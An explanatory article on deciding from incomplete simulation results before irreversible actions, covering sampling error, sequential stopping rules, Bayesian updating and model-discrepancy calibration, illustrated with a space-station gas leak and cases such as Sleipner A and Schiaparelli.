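# Acting on partial simulation results before an irreversible decision

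## What makes a simulation result partial and a decision irreversible?

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates how a real system would behave under given inputs. People use such programs when testing the real system would be dangerous or take decades, and they often have to decide before the simulation work is finished. A partial result is an output available before the planned runs, computation, inputs or tests against reality are complete. Acting on one does little harm if people can correct a bad choice later. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would bring losses that are large compared with what is at stake.

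*Computationally-Optimal Real-Resource Strategies for Independent, Uninterruptible Methods* (Einav and Fehling, 1990) gives the example of a corrosive, explosive gas leaking into the air of a space station. The station's computer holds several remedies, including sealing off the contaminated area, neutralising the gas chemically and opening a non-vital section to space. The crew can simulate each remedy first, but only one at a time, and the gas builds up while the computer works. If two simulations are finished and a third is still running, the crew has only partial results and must decide whether to act on them or wait. Opening a section to space is irreversible because the crew can't recover the air it lets out.

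### Four kinds of incompleteness

That depends partly on what is missing. A result can be partial in four ways, and more computing cures only two of them.

The simplest reason a result is partial is that too few runs have finished, which leaves sampling error. Say the program includes random air currents, so that every run comes out a little differently, and the crew has 20 of the 1,000 planned runs. The sealed door fails in two of them. The estimated failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the rate that an endless series of runs would give. If the share of failures stays the same over all 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

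A program may also solve its equations inaccurately because the computation is too coarse or the answer has not yet settled. Engineers calculate the forces in a large structure by dividing it into small blocks, or finite elements, and a poor division can miss a force concentrated in a small area. The concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991 after a wall failed. According to SINTEF, the research organisation that advised the investigation, the finite element calculation had underestimated the shear stresses (those that push one part of a wall past the next) by 47%. Solving the same equations more carefully would have removed that error, but not a second one in the design rules for concrete. As Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall should have failed at a water head of 120 metres under those rules,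 but it failed at about 65.

Verification means looking for numerical errors by checking that the program solves its equations correctly. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) describes it as a purely mathematical exercise, so in principle an engineer can do it without any observations of the world. In practice, it may require more computer time than the engineer has. A turbulence simulation that resolves every eddy takes far more computer time than one that approximates the small ones.

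A simulation result can also be partial because the simulation lacks data. In 2025, astronomers estimated a chance of about 4% that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in December 2032. Computing the orbit more precisely would not have changed that estimate, because the uncertainty came from having too few measurements of the asteroid's position. The James Webb Space Telescope provided more on 18 and 26 February 2026, and Strickland (2026) reported in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of about 22,900 kilometres.

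Sometimes a simulation result is partial because the model omits a whole physical process. In 2007, the United Nations' climate science panel (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, excluding future rapid changes in ice flow, according to a table reproduced on the climate science blog RealClimate (2007). The panel left these changes out because models of the key processes did not yet exist, as the IPCC (2007) wrote in its list of uncertainties. The ice-sheet models of the time did not include ice streams, the fast-moving channels within an ice sheet, or movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. Running those models more times would not have added the missing processes to the projection.

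The last way is harder to notice, because the result looks finished: nobody has yet compared it with reality. The European test lander Schiaparelli hit Mars in 2016 at about 150 metres per second. The list of root causes in BBC News' *Schiaparelli* includes "insufficient computer modelling of the parachute dynamics", which sounds like a plea for more computer time. The wording in Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* is more exact. The modelling was not conservative enough, and it led the designers to expect much gentler motion than the craft met in flight. More runs of the same parachute model would have given the same gentle motion. (The parachute was not the whole story. The inquiry thought the lander might still have come down safely with better checks on its sensor data.)

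Validation means comparing a model's output with observations of the real system, for a stated use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) strictly separates validation from calibration, which means adjusting the model's parameters so that its output fits observations. Data used for calibration cannot then serve as an independent test. Even with the best parameter values, a gap usually remains between the model and the real system. This gap is called model discrepancy, and more runs do not reduce it.

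Though computing cannot replace a test against reality, a bad computation can spoil one. *Verification and Validation* (2021), on simulations of turbulence, splits the total error of a simulation into input error, numerical error and modelling error. The investigator wants the modelling error, but can observe only the comparison error, which is the simulated value minus the measured one. The modelling error then lies somewhere in the interval

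comparison error ± validation uncertainty,

where the validation uncertainty combines the doubts about the inputs, the numerical solution and the measurement itself. Suppose a simulated temperature is 3 degrees below the measured one and the validation uncertainty is 5 degrees. The model's own error could be anything from 8 degrees too low to 2 degrees too high. Refining the computation narrows that interval, so it is worth doing even where the real worry is the model.

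### Degrees of irreversibility

Extinction is permanent, but most changes that people call irreversible are slow or expensive to undo, to widely varying degrees. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of environmental research, distinguishes "categorical" irreversibility, where no reversal is possible, from "relative" irreversibility, which depends on a human time scale. Only about a quarter of the articles that made substantial use of the terms defined them. The climate panel's current glossary uses the relative sense, defining a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The loss of an ice sheet can therefore be irreversible on the time scale of city planning but reversible on a geological one.

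Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, replaces the yes-or-no question of reversibility with a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. He places a decision on the scale by how long its effects last, what revoking it would cost, and whether something else could replace what is lost. On the space station, opening a storage section to space is a nuisance if a supply ship is due next week and the crew has other storage. With no ship due and no other storage, it is close to final. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* similarly notes that after a forest is cleared for farmland, a secondary forest may grow back that looks much like the old one but has a different ecology.

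Whether a decision is irreversible also depends on who bears the loss. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, define irreversibility as always relative to a certain party. For example, the owner of a dam may be able to write it off and drain the reservoir, but that would not give the families who left the valley thirty years earlier their village back.

Waiting is often irreversible, just as acting can be. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) identifies two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions". A power company that installs scrubbers cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, so a cost-benefit analysis that ignores this is biased towards acting. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years after emissions fall, so an analysis that ignores this is biased towards delay. Which effect is larger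 depends on how uncertain the costs and benefits are and how quickly that uncertainty will be resolved, so no general rule favours waiting.

Waiting can also lose an opportunity. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes two narrow opportunities for the Webb observations in February 2026, with the next expected in 2028. Sometimes delay loses money for good. After the loss of Sleipner A, each day without gas production meant perhaps $1 million in lost income. The engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from twenty years earlier, and most of it was built by the time the new computer results arrived.

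### Expected cost and updating

Comparing such losses requires a common measure, usually expected loss. An action's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

Einav and Fehling's analysis covers thinking as well as acting. In their example, doing nothing costs 2 units, and a crew has two methods of finding a remedy. The first produces a remedy that costs 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, and the second does so with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. The crew may use either method repeatedly, and always carries out the cheapest remedy found so far. With time for one simulation, it should choose the first method, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The expected cost drops to 0.32 with two simulations and 0.153 with three. The first simulation therefore saves 1.3 units, while the third saves less than 0.2.

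So far, running a simulation has added no damage. If each one instead adds 0.2 units from the accumulating gas (an invented figure), the total damage is 0.9 for one simulation, 0.72 for two and about 0.75 for three, so a crew that had to fix the number in advance should run two. Einav and Fehling likewise define the best strategy as the one with the lowest expected cost of deliberation and execution together. However, their calculation assumes that the simulated cost of a remedy is its true cost. If the program omits a reaction between the gas and the door seals, a third simulation will not reveal it.

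Pindyck points out that when damage rises steeply beyond some threshold, the expected cost can be very different from the cost of the average outcome. If the gas exceeds the explosive level in one simulation run out of ten, its average across all runs can still be well below that level and look harmless. The expected cost, however, includes a tenth of the cost of losing the space station.

The probabilities in these sums should change as results come in. The probability before seeing a result is the prior, and the probability after seeing it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, which is easiest to see by counting cases. The figures here are invented. The crew thinks a sealed door has a 60% chance of holding. They lose 100 units if the door fails and nothing if it holds, while venting the section loses 30 for certain. Sealing has an expected loss of 40, so the crew should vent.

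Now a quick, coarse simulation predicts that the door will hold. In earlier use, such simulations were favourable in 90% of cases where the door would hold and 30% of cases where it would fail. Out of 100 leaks like this one, the door would hold in 60, and the simulation would be favourable in 54 of those. The door would fail in the other 40, and the simulation would be favourable in 12 of those. So 54 of the 66 favourable simulations would be right, and the posterior probability that the door will hold is about 82%. Sealing now has an expected loss of 18, and the crew should seal.

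The rough, unfinished result rightly reversed the decision, but this depends on the assumption that doors that fail get a favourable simulation only 30% of the time. If the rate is 70%, the posterior is only 66%, sealing has an expected loss of 34, and venting is still the right choice. The crew can't find out which rate is correct by running the program again, because that requires a record of real doors.

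### Chance, parameters and models

The crew's 60% combines different kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation, because air currents vary from one leak to the next and even a perfect program could give only odds. Another is an unknown parameter, the leak rate, which has a definite value that a gauge would measure. There is also model uncertainty, which means not knowing which model, if any, describes the system well enough for the decision. Here, the crew doesn't know whether the program correctly describes the gas near a hot seal.

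In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty slightly differently, into uncertainty within a model, uncertainty across a set of candidate models (different parameter values count as different models here) and uncertainty about whether any candidate is adequate. The third kind is a problem for Bayes' rule, because a prior over models divides 100% of the probability among the listed models even if the right one is missing. New evidence then shifts probability towards the least bad candidate, which can reach 95% even if it is a poor model. Ghirri and colleagues suggest reading such a probability as a belief that the model is the best approximation available. That seems right, but the 95% is then no longer the chance that the model is correct, and a decision-maker who treats it as that chance when calculating an expected cost will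 be too confident.

While the third simulation is running, the crew can commit now by venting the section based on the two finished simulations, or it can wait for the third result while gas accumulates. The OECD's decision tree has only these two branches. Economists call the gain from waiting to learn "quasi-option value". The crew can also commit in part by shutting the door, which it can reopen, and keeping the vent closed until the simulation finishes.

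## How much do unfinished simulation runs already tell?

Suppose the space station's program is right about the gas, the seals and the air currents, so that 1,000 runs would give the crew a reliable failure rate for the sealed door. The crew has 20 runs, with two failures. How far this estimate is likely to be off depends on how much single runs differ and on how many there are:

standard error = spread of single runs / √(number of runs).

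For an event that either happens or doesn't, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of runs in which it happens. With p = 0.1 the spread is 0.3, and dividing by √20 gives the standard error of about 7 percentage points mentioned earlier. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, halving it takes four times as many runs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

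Whether 7 points is good enough depends on the decision. A failed door loses the crew 100 units and venting loses 30, so sealing is better if the failure rate is below 30%. If the true rate were 30%, only about 3.5% of batches of 20 runs would have two or fewer failures, so the crew already has fairly strong grounds for sealing. The other 980 runs would mostly refine the estimated failure rate, whose exact value doesn't matter to the decision as long as it is below 30%.

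The formula doesn't work when no run fails. With zero failures in 20 runs, both the estimated rate and its standard error are zero, as if the door were perfect. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore uses 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. That bound is 15% after 20 runs without a failure (14% by exact calculation) and 1% after 300. A crew that could tolerate only one failure in 1,000 leaks would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, so even the full set of 1,000 wouldn't be enough.

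For an output such as peak pressure, the crew also has to estimate the spread from the same few runs. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* that a sample can understate the true spread, which makes the error band too narrow. If the outputs follow a bell curve, one in twenty batches of five runs will give a spread less than 42% of the true one. With batches of 20 runs, one in twenty will give a spread less than 73% of the true one.

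### When the fast runs are the safe ones

The finished runs often aren't a random sample of the planned ones, though these calculations treat them as one. If a computer starts all 1,000 runs at once, the quick ones finish first. Simulating gas near its explosive limit may require much smaller time steps, in which case the dangerous runs take longest and some of them crash.

Suppose 900 of the runs are easy, with a failure rate of 2%, and 100 are difficult, with a failure rate of 60% (all figures are invented). The complete set would have 78 failures, or 7.8%. At the deadline, all the easy runs have finished but only ten of the difficult ones, which gives 24 failures in 910 runs. The crew therefore estimates a failure rate of 2.6% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which is about ten standard errors below the correct rate of 7.8%. Einav and Fehling rule out this problem by assuming that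 a simulation's running time is independent of the cost of the remedy it finds.

A crude safeguard is to calculate the failure rate twice, first assuming that all 90 unfinished runs held and then that all of them failed. This gives a range of 2.4% to 11.4%, which is wide but contains the true value. The crew could also start the runs in small random batches and use a batch only once every run in it has ended. Crashed runs need similar care, because replacing each one with a new run that happens to finish removes the difficult cases from the sample while making it look complete.

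### Looking at results as they arrive

A crew with a running computer will look at the results more than once, and each extra look adds to the risk of a false alarm. Suppose two remedies are equally good and the crew compares them with a test at the 5% level. If the crew looks only once, after a number of runs fixed in advance, it will wrongly find a difference in 5% of cases. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the error rates that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 for repeated looks. With five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2%. It rises to 37.4% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000.

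The running average wanders, so every look gives it another opportunity to cross the threshold by chance. Five separate tests on fresh data would have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The risk here is lower because each look reuses the earlier runs. Looking is harmful only if the crew acts on the first alarm. Once they have vented the section, they can't undo it, even if the difference would have disappeared in later runs. Stopping early also exaggerates real differences, as *SNOOP* (2006) notes, because the crew is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up.

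After an alarm, the crew can run a fresh batch of simulations, of a size fixed beforehand, and judge by that batch alone, which is rarely possible in a medical trial. If there is no time for this, the crew has to require stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's correction uses the same stricter threshold throughout. With three looks, the difference must reach 2.289 standard errors at any of them instead of the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's correction lowers the threshold from 3.471 at the first look to 2.454 at the second and 2.004 at the third. It seems the better fit for an irreversible step, because only an overwhelming early result crosses the threshold, and a crew that waits for all the runs faces nearly the usual one. Pocock's correction lets the crew stop sooner when the difference is large, which matters if gas is building up.

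Both schemes require the crew to schedule its looks in advance, which is awkward when a shared computer delivers results irregularly. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with error spending. The crew decides beforehand how much of its 5% allowance it may have used by the time a given share of the runs is complete, then calculates the threshold for each look from that. In the chapter's example, a first look planned at 33% of the data slips to 38%, which raises the level for that look from 2.26% to 2.53% and lowers the level for the second from 2.17% to 2.04%. The guarantee fails if the timing depends on the results, for example if the crew takes an extra look because the last one came close.

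Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the crew check the results after every run. Wald described it in a restricted report in 1943 and made it public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). The crew chooses two failure rates to tell apart, one on each side of the 30% at which its decision changes, say 20% and 40%. It also sets two error rates. Here α, the chance of venting when the failure rate is 20%, is 5%, and β, the chance of sealing when the rate is 40%, is 1%, because that mistake is worse.

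After each run, the crew updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the rate is 40%, divided by their probability if it is 20%. The ratio starts at 1. A failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a door that holds multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The rule is then:

- vent if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 19.8;
- seal if it falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.0105;
- otherwise, run another simulation.

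Twenty runs with two failures bring the ratio to 2² × 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.023. That isn't low enough to seal, but it would be after three more runs in which the door holds. Using the approximations in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, this test takes about 46 runs on average if the failure rate is 20% and 28 if it is 40%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs roughly 80. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer runs on average when the failure rate is either 20% or 40%.

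The test takes longer when the true rate falls in between. At about 29%, it takes some 68 runs on average and occasionally far more. But sealing and venting have almost the same expected loss at that rate, so the crew can cap the number of runs without risking much.

Wald's test answers a yes-or-no question. A crew that wants an estimate would normally use a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of cases. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence instead gives an interval after every run, and in 95% of cases all of these intervals contain the true value, so the crew can stop at any time, for any reason, and still have a valid interval.

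Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula for an output with a spread of at most 1 unit and no more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. After t runs the interval is

average ± 1.7 × √[(ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t],

where α is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. After 1,000 runs this gives ±0.13, against ±0.06 for the ordinary interval. Better-tuned versions stay within twice the ordinary width, according to Howard and colleagues. Because of the square root, twice the width means that the crew may need up to four times as many runs to reach the same precision. That is a high price if it could have settled on three looks beforehand, but a fair one if nobody knows when the deadline will fall.

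### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think these corrections address the wrong question. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that long-run error rates are inappropriate for interpreting data, and that analysts should follow the likelihood principle, under which results bear on a hypothesis only through their probability under that hypothesis. Suppose the second failure came in the twentieth run. The probability of the results is then proportional to p²(1 − p)¹⁸, whether the crew had planned to do 20 runs or to stop at the second failure. For a given prior, Bayes' rule therefore gives the same posterior under either plan.

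The argument is sound under three conditions. The decision to stop may depend on the results in the analysis, but not on other information about the door, such as runs that the crew glimpsed and then left out. The probabilities assigned to the results must be right, which they aren't if difficult runs are missing. The crew also needs a prior that it would have defended before seeing any results.

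A poorly chosen prior can make a crew too confident in partial results. Suppose rival remedies are often exactly equal, but the crew's prior treats all differences as equally likely and gives no weight to zero. If the crew looks at the results five times and acts as soon as it is 97.5% sure which remedy is better, it will act at exactly the same moments as a crew using a 5% significance test without correcting for repeated looks. When the remedies are equal, it will become confident that one is better 14% of the time. With a prior that put half its weight on "no difference", the crew would have needed much stronger evidence to act.

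For a single leak, with a record of earlier leaks to supply the prior, the Bayesian calculation gives the crew the probability that this door will hold, which is what they need. But an agency that approves hundreds of designs from companies with a stake in the outcome can't check what each company believed beforehand, so it has good reason to decide in advance when to look at partial results and what error rates to accept.

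### Combining coarse and accurate computations

More runs don't help if each one is too coarse. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the size of the blocks gives eight times as many of them, and often twice as many time steps, so the cost rises about sixteenfold. Richardson extrapolation estimates the result of a much finer computation from two or three coarse ones. It relies on the numerical error shrinking in a regular way, in proportion to the block size raised to some power q. If each computation halves the block size, the estimate is

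fine result + (fine result − coarse result) / (2^q − 1).

Suppose the program's error should fall with the square of the block size. Then q is 2, and each halving should change the result by a quarter as much as the one before. The calculated pressure on the door is 80 units with one-metre blocks, 92 with half-metre blocks and 95 with quarter-metre blocks. The first refinement added 12 and the second added 3, as expected, so the crew can extrapolate to 95 + 3/3 = 96. If the second refinement had added 10, the error would not yet be shrinking as expected, and the crew would know only that the calculated pressure was still rising, with no basis for extrapolating.

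When results also vary at random, the crew can combine many runs of the fast program with a few runs of the accurate one, a technique called multi-fidelity estimation. They average the fast program's output over many runs, then run both programs on the same few sets of inputs and add the average difference between them to the fast program's average. For example, if 1,000 fast runs give a mean peak concentration of 40 units, and the accurate program comes out 4 units higher on average in ten paired runs, the estimate is 44 units.

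The gain comes from the differences between paired accurate and quick runs, which vary much less than the outputs. If single outputs have a standard deviation of 10 and the differences have a standard deviation of 2, then 1,000 quick runs and 10 paired differences give a standard error of √(100/1,000 + 4/10), or about 0.7. Ten accurate runs alone would give 3.2, and reaching 0.7 would take 200. If a quick run takes a hundredth of the computation of an accurate one, the combination takes about as much computation as 20 accurate runs.

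The faster program can be wrong by a constant amount without distorting the estimate, because the paired runs correct for it. But its results must rise and fall with those of the accurate program. If the faster program misses an explosion that occurs in one case out of a hundred, ten paired runs will contain no such case about 90% of the time, and the correction will then miss the explosion too.

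### When to stop computing

Besides judging how much it can learn from a given set of runs, a crew has to decide whether to start another. Einav and Fehling make this decision by working backwards. The table applies this approach to their two methods of finding a remedy, with doing nothing costing 2 units, as before. For each situation, it gives the lowest expected cost and the method to simulate next.

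| Cost of the best option in hand | No simulations left | One left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 (first method) | 0.32 (first method) | 0.153 (second method) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 (second method) | 0.25 (second method) | 0.125 (second method) |

Each column is calculated from the one to its left. Suppose a crew has two simulations left and has found nothing better than the 2-unit option. The first method has a 40% chance of finding a free remedy, a 50% chance of finding one that costs 1, and a 10% chance of finding no improvement. With one simulation then left, the expected cost is 0 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third, so the total for the first method is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.32. The second method's chances are 50%, 10% and 40%, which give 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.33, so the first method is slightly better.

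With three simulations left, the order reverses, at 0.153 for the second method and 0.157 for the first. The second method is riskier because it often finds a free remedy but also often finds nothing useful, and a crew with two more attempts can take that risk.

These simulations add no damage, so running another one never hurts. Einav and Fehling then assume that each simulation adds 0.2 units of damage and let the crew stop after any result. A crew that must fix the number of simulations in advance does best with two, for an expected total damage of 0.72. If it can stop as soon as it has a free remedy, the expected total falls to 0.63 with at most two simulations and 0.51 with at most three. A third simulation is not worth committing to in advance, but the option to run it is useful because the crew uses it only when the first two have not produced a free remedy.

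If a crew already has a remedy that involves 1 unit of damage, another simulation of the second method has a 50% chance of saving that unit. The expected saving is 0.5 units, so the crew should keep simulating while each simulation adds less than 0.5 units of damage and act once it adds more. This is a simple example of what economists call the value of information.

The calculation assumes that the crew knows the probabilities for each method and that all simulations are independent, even those that repeat the same method. Einav and Fehling call the independence assumption "very strong". If two failed attempts suggest that this leak is difficult, a third attempt is less promising than the table implies, and the crew should stop sooner.

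### Dividing the runs among rival options

Comparing several remedies raises a further problem, because time spent on one is not available for another. Equal shares waste runs on options that are clearly bad. A standard alternative, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2000, is optimal computing budget allocation. Each option other than the current best receives runs in proportion to

(spread of its results / its distance from the best option)².

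The current best remedy's share of the runs depends on all the others. Suppose three remedies have estimated losses of 10, 11 and 15 units and equal spreads. The second is 1 unit from the best and the third is 5 units away, so the second gets 25 times as many runs as the third. Out of 510 runs, the best two get about 250 each and the third gets 10. These distances are estimates, so the crew has to begin with a small equal batch for every remedy and adjust as results come in. If the first batch is too small, bad luck can make a good remedy look much worse than it is, and it will then get too few runs to correct the estimate.

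Often the designs form a continuous range, such as every size of vent opening, and the crew can test only some of them. Wang and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of runs among such designs when the random variation in results differs from design to design. More runs per design give a better estimate of its spread but leave fewer runs for other designs. In their analysis, the best number of runs per design grows only with the logarithm of the total, so going from 1,000 total runs to a million roughly doubles it.

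Once the budget is spent, the crew has to choose, and the design with the lowest average loss is a tempting choice. Some of its lead is probably luck. Among ten equally good designs, the one that looks best will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing, from the designs actually simulated, the one with the lowest value of

predicted loss + coefficient × remaining uncertainty.

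Suppose design A has a predicted loss of 20 with an uncertainty of 6, design B has a predicted loss of 22 with an uncertainty of 2, and the coefficient is 2. A scores 32 and B scores 26, so the crew should choose B. During the search, Wang and colleagues subtract the uncertainty instead of adding it. A then scores 8 and B scores 18, so A remains a candidate while there is still time to test it. A poor result in the search uses up only one run, whereas the crew can't reverse the final choice.

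This advice conflicts with minimising expected loss, which would favour A by 2 units. Wang and colleagues derive their rule by minimising an upper limit on how far the chosen design can fall short of the best one, so it protects against a bad outcome but gives a somewhat worse result on average. For an irreversible choice, that trade is worthwhile if damage rises steeply with the size of the error, or if the crew doubts its own predictions. But the formula includes only the uncertainty from having made a limited number of runs, so the rule adds no penalty for model discrepancy.

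## How far can a model's stated uncertainty be trusted?

After all 1,000 runs, the crew may estimate that the doors fail 10% of the time, with a standard error of only 1 percentage point. The real doors could still fail 25% of the time, because the program may represent the space station inaccurately, and more runs don't correct that.

### An equation with a term for the gap

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave this gap its own term in the analysis. In its usual form, their equation is

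observation = model output at its best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error,

or, in symbols, z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε. (The original also multiplied the model output by an unknown factor, which most later papers set to 1, according to Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*.) Here x stands for conditions that people can set or measure, such as the air temperature, and θ for parameters that they have to infer, such as the leak rate. The measurement error ε changes at random from one reading to the next. The discrepancy δ is the same whenever the conditions are the same, so averaging many readings removes ε but leaves δ.

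Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown curve and give it a Gaussian process prior, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. At each value of x, the discrepancy follows a bell curve, often centred on zero, and its values at neighbouring points are similar. In one common version, the correlation between the discrepancies at x and x′ is exp(−γ(x − x′)²). With γ = 1, the correlation is 0.78 for points half a unit apart and 0.02 for points two units apart. Observations therefore reveal a lot about the discrepancy nearby and almost nothing about it further away.

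### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tried this method on an example where they knew the truth, a machine that turns effort into work. The simulation model is a straight line, work = θ × effort, where θ is the machine's efficiency before any losses. The true θ is 0.65, but the real machine also has friction, so its work is 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort). The loss is about 5% at an effort of 1 and 17% at an effort of 4.

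An analyst who leaves out the discrepancy fits a straight line to the observations. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) gives the resulting estimates for efforts between 0.1 and 4. The last column shows how far each estimate is from the truth.

| Observations | Estimated efficiency | Standard error | Standard errors below 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
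| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | no limit |

A straight line fitted to data that include points where friction matters will have a slope lower than the true one. The standard error measures only how precisely the data fix the fitted line, so more data make the analyst more certain of a wrong value.

The wrong value also depends on which efforts the data cover. With unlimited observations, the estimate is 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. By luck, one batch of 31 observations at low effort gave 0.656, which is almost exactly right. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.611.

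The model's predictions are also inaccurate. At an effort of 6, beyond the data in the table, the line fitted to 91 observations predicts 3.43 units of work, with a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 3.6, but the real machine produces 3.0. Using the true efficiency without adding the missing friction to the model would make this prediction worse (0.65 × 6 = 3.9), because the fitted value partly compensates for that friction.

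O'Hagan's second example is closer to the crew's situation, because the observations can stop before the event that matters. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium does. The simulated temperature also rises and falls, but the model uses the wrong law of cooling. When fitted to 91 early readings, the model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 with a standard error of 1.6, while the true peak is 12.2. With readings that continue well past the peak, the estimate improves to 11.85, but the standard error falls to 0.08, so the true peak is still four standard errors away.

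When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term to the simple machine, predictions within the range of the data became sound and improved with more observations. The interval for the efficiency became much wider and no longer shrank around the wrong value, but it still excluded the true value, 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) lists the estimates as 0.535 from 31 observations and 0.533 from 61, both further from the true value than the straight-line fit's estimate.

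The estimates improved only when Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used what an engineer would know about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates then rose to 0.641 and 0.638.

### Why the data can't separate the two

For any efficiency the analyst chooses, some discrepancy curve makes the sum match reality exactly. The table shows this for two choices.

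| Effort | Real work | Model output if θ = 0.65 | Discrepancy needed | Model output if θ = 0.57 | Discrepancy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.650 | −0.031 | 0.570 | +0.049 |
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 | −0.118 | 1.140 | +0.042 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 | −0.433 | 2.280 | −0.113 |

Both choices reproduce the real output, so even perfect measurements at every effort from 0 to 4 could not distinguish them. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies, so it pulls the estimate towards 0.57 and away from the true value, which requires a discrepancy of −0.433 at an effort of 4.

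This also explains why predictions within the range of the data are safe. The analyst needs only the sum of model output and discrepancy there, which the data determine. Beyond the data, the correlation fades and the estimated discrepancy returns towards zero, which leaves the uncorrected model. At an effort of 6, the interval still covered the real output, but extra observations between 0 and 4 didn't narrow it, and predictions got worse at larger efforts.

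A decision-maker can trust a model's stated uncertainty much further when the decision concerns conditions like those already observed. Irreversible decisions often concern conditions unlike those, such as a hotter climate or a larger leak.

### Recent attempts to separate them

Work published in 2025 and 2026 hasn't removed the need for outside knowledge. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework as still widely considered a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data. But when the goal is to learn parameters, the prior on the discrepancy can keep affecting the estimates no matter how much data people collect.

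Even the likely size of the discrepancy is hard to learn. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) reports a test in which the analysis was given the true discrepancy curve. It still couldn't identify the two settings that govern how large such curves tend to be and how quickly they vary, because quite different pairs of settings fitted about equally well. Those settings determine how wide the interval becomes away from the data, so the interval's stated width is partly a guess.

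Measuring a second quantity can help distinguish a wrong parameter value from a flaw in the model. If the crew's program predicts both pressure and temperature, a wrong leak rate should cause a particular combination of errors in the two, which an unrelated flaw is less likely to produce. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists such joint calibration among the ways to reduce this confusion. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) applies it to a lithium-ion battery and distinguishes parameters that the data constrain strongly from those they constrain weakly.

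Another approach, used in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026), is to choose a prior that stops the discrepancy from reproducing the effect of changing the parameters. This gives a single estimate, which may be wrong. In the simple machine, changing the efficiency tilts the line, so the discrepancy cannot include any tilt, and the estimate returns to the best-fitting slope of about 0.57.

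Li and Xiong instead split the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part that grows as the parameter moves away from it. They proved that this makes the parameter identifiable if the analyst fixes the average of the first part in advance. For the simple machine, assuming an average of zero over the whole range gives an estimate of 0.574. Assuming an average of zero only for efforts up to 1, where friction is slight, gives 0.629, and using the correct average gives 0.650. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on the assumed average, though a rough idea of where the model works best may be enough to improve it.

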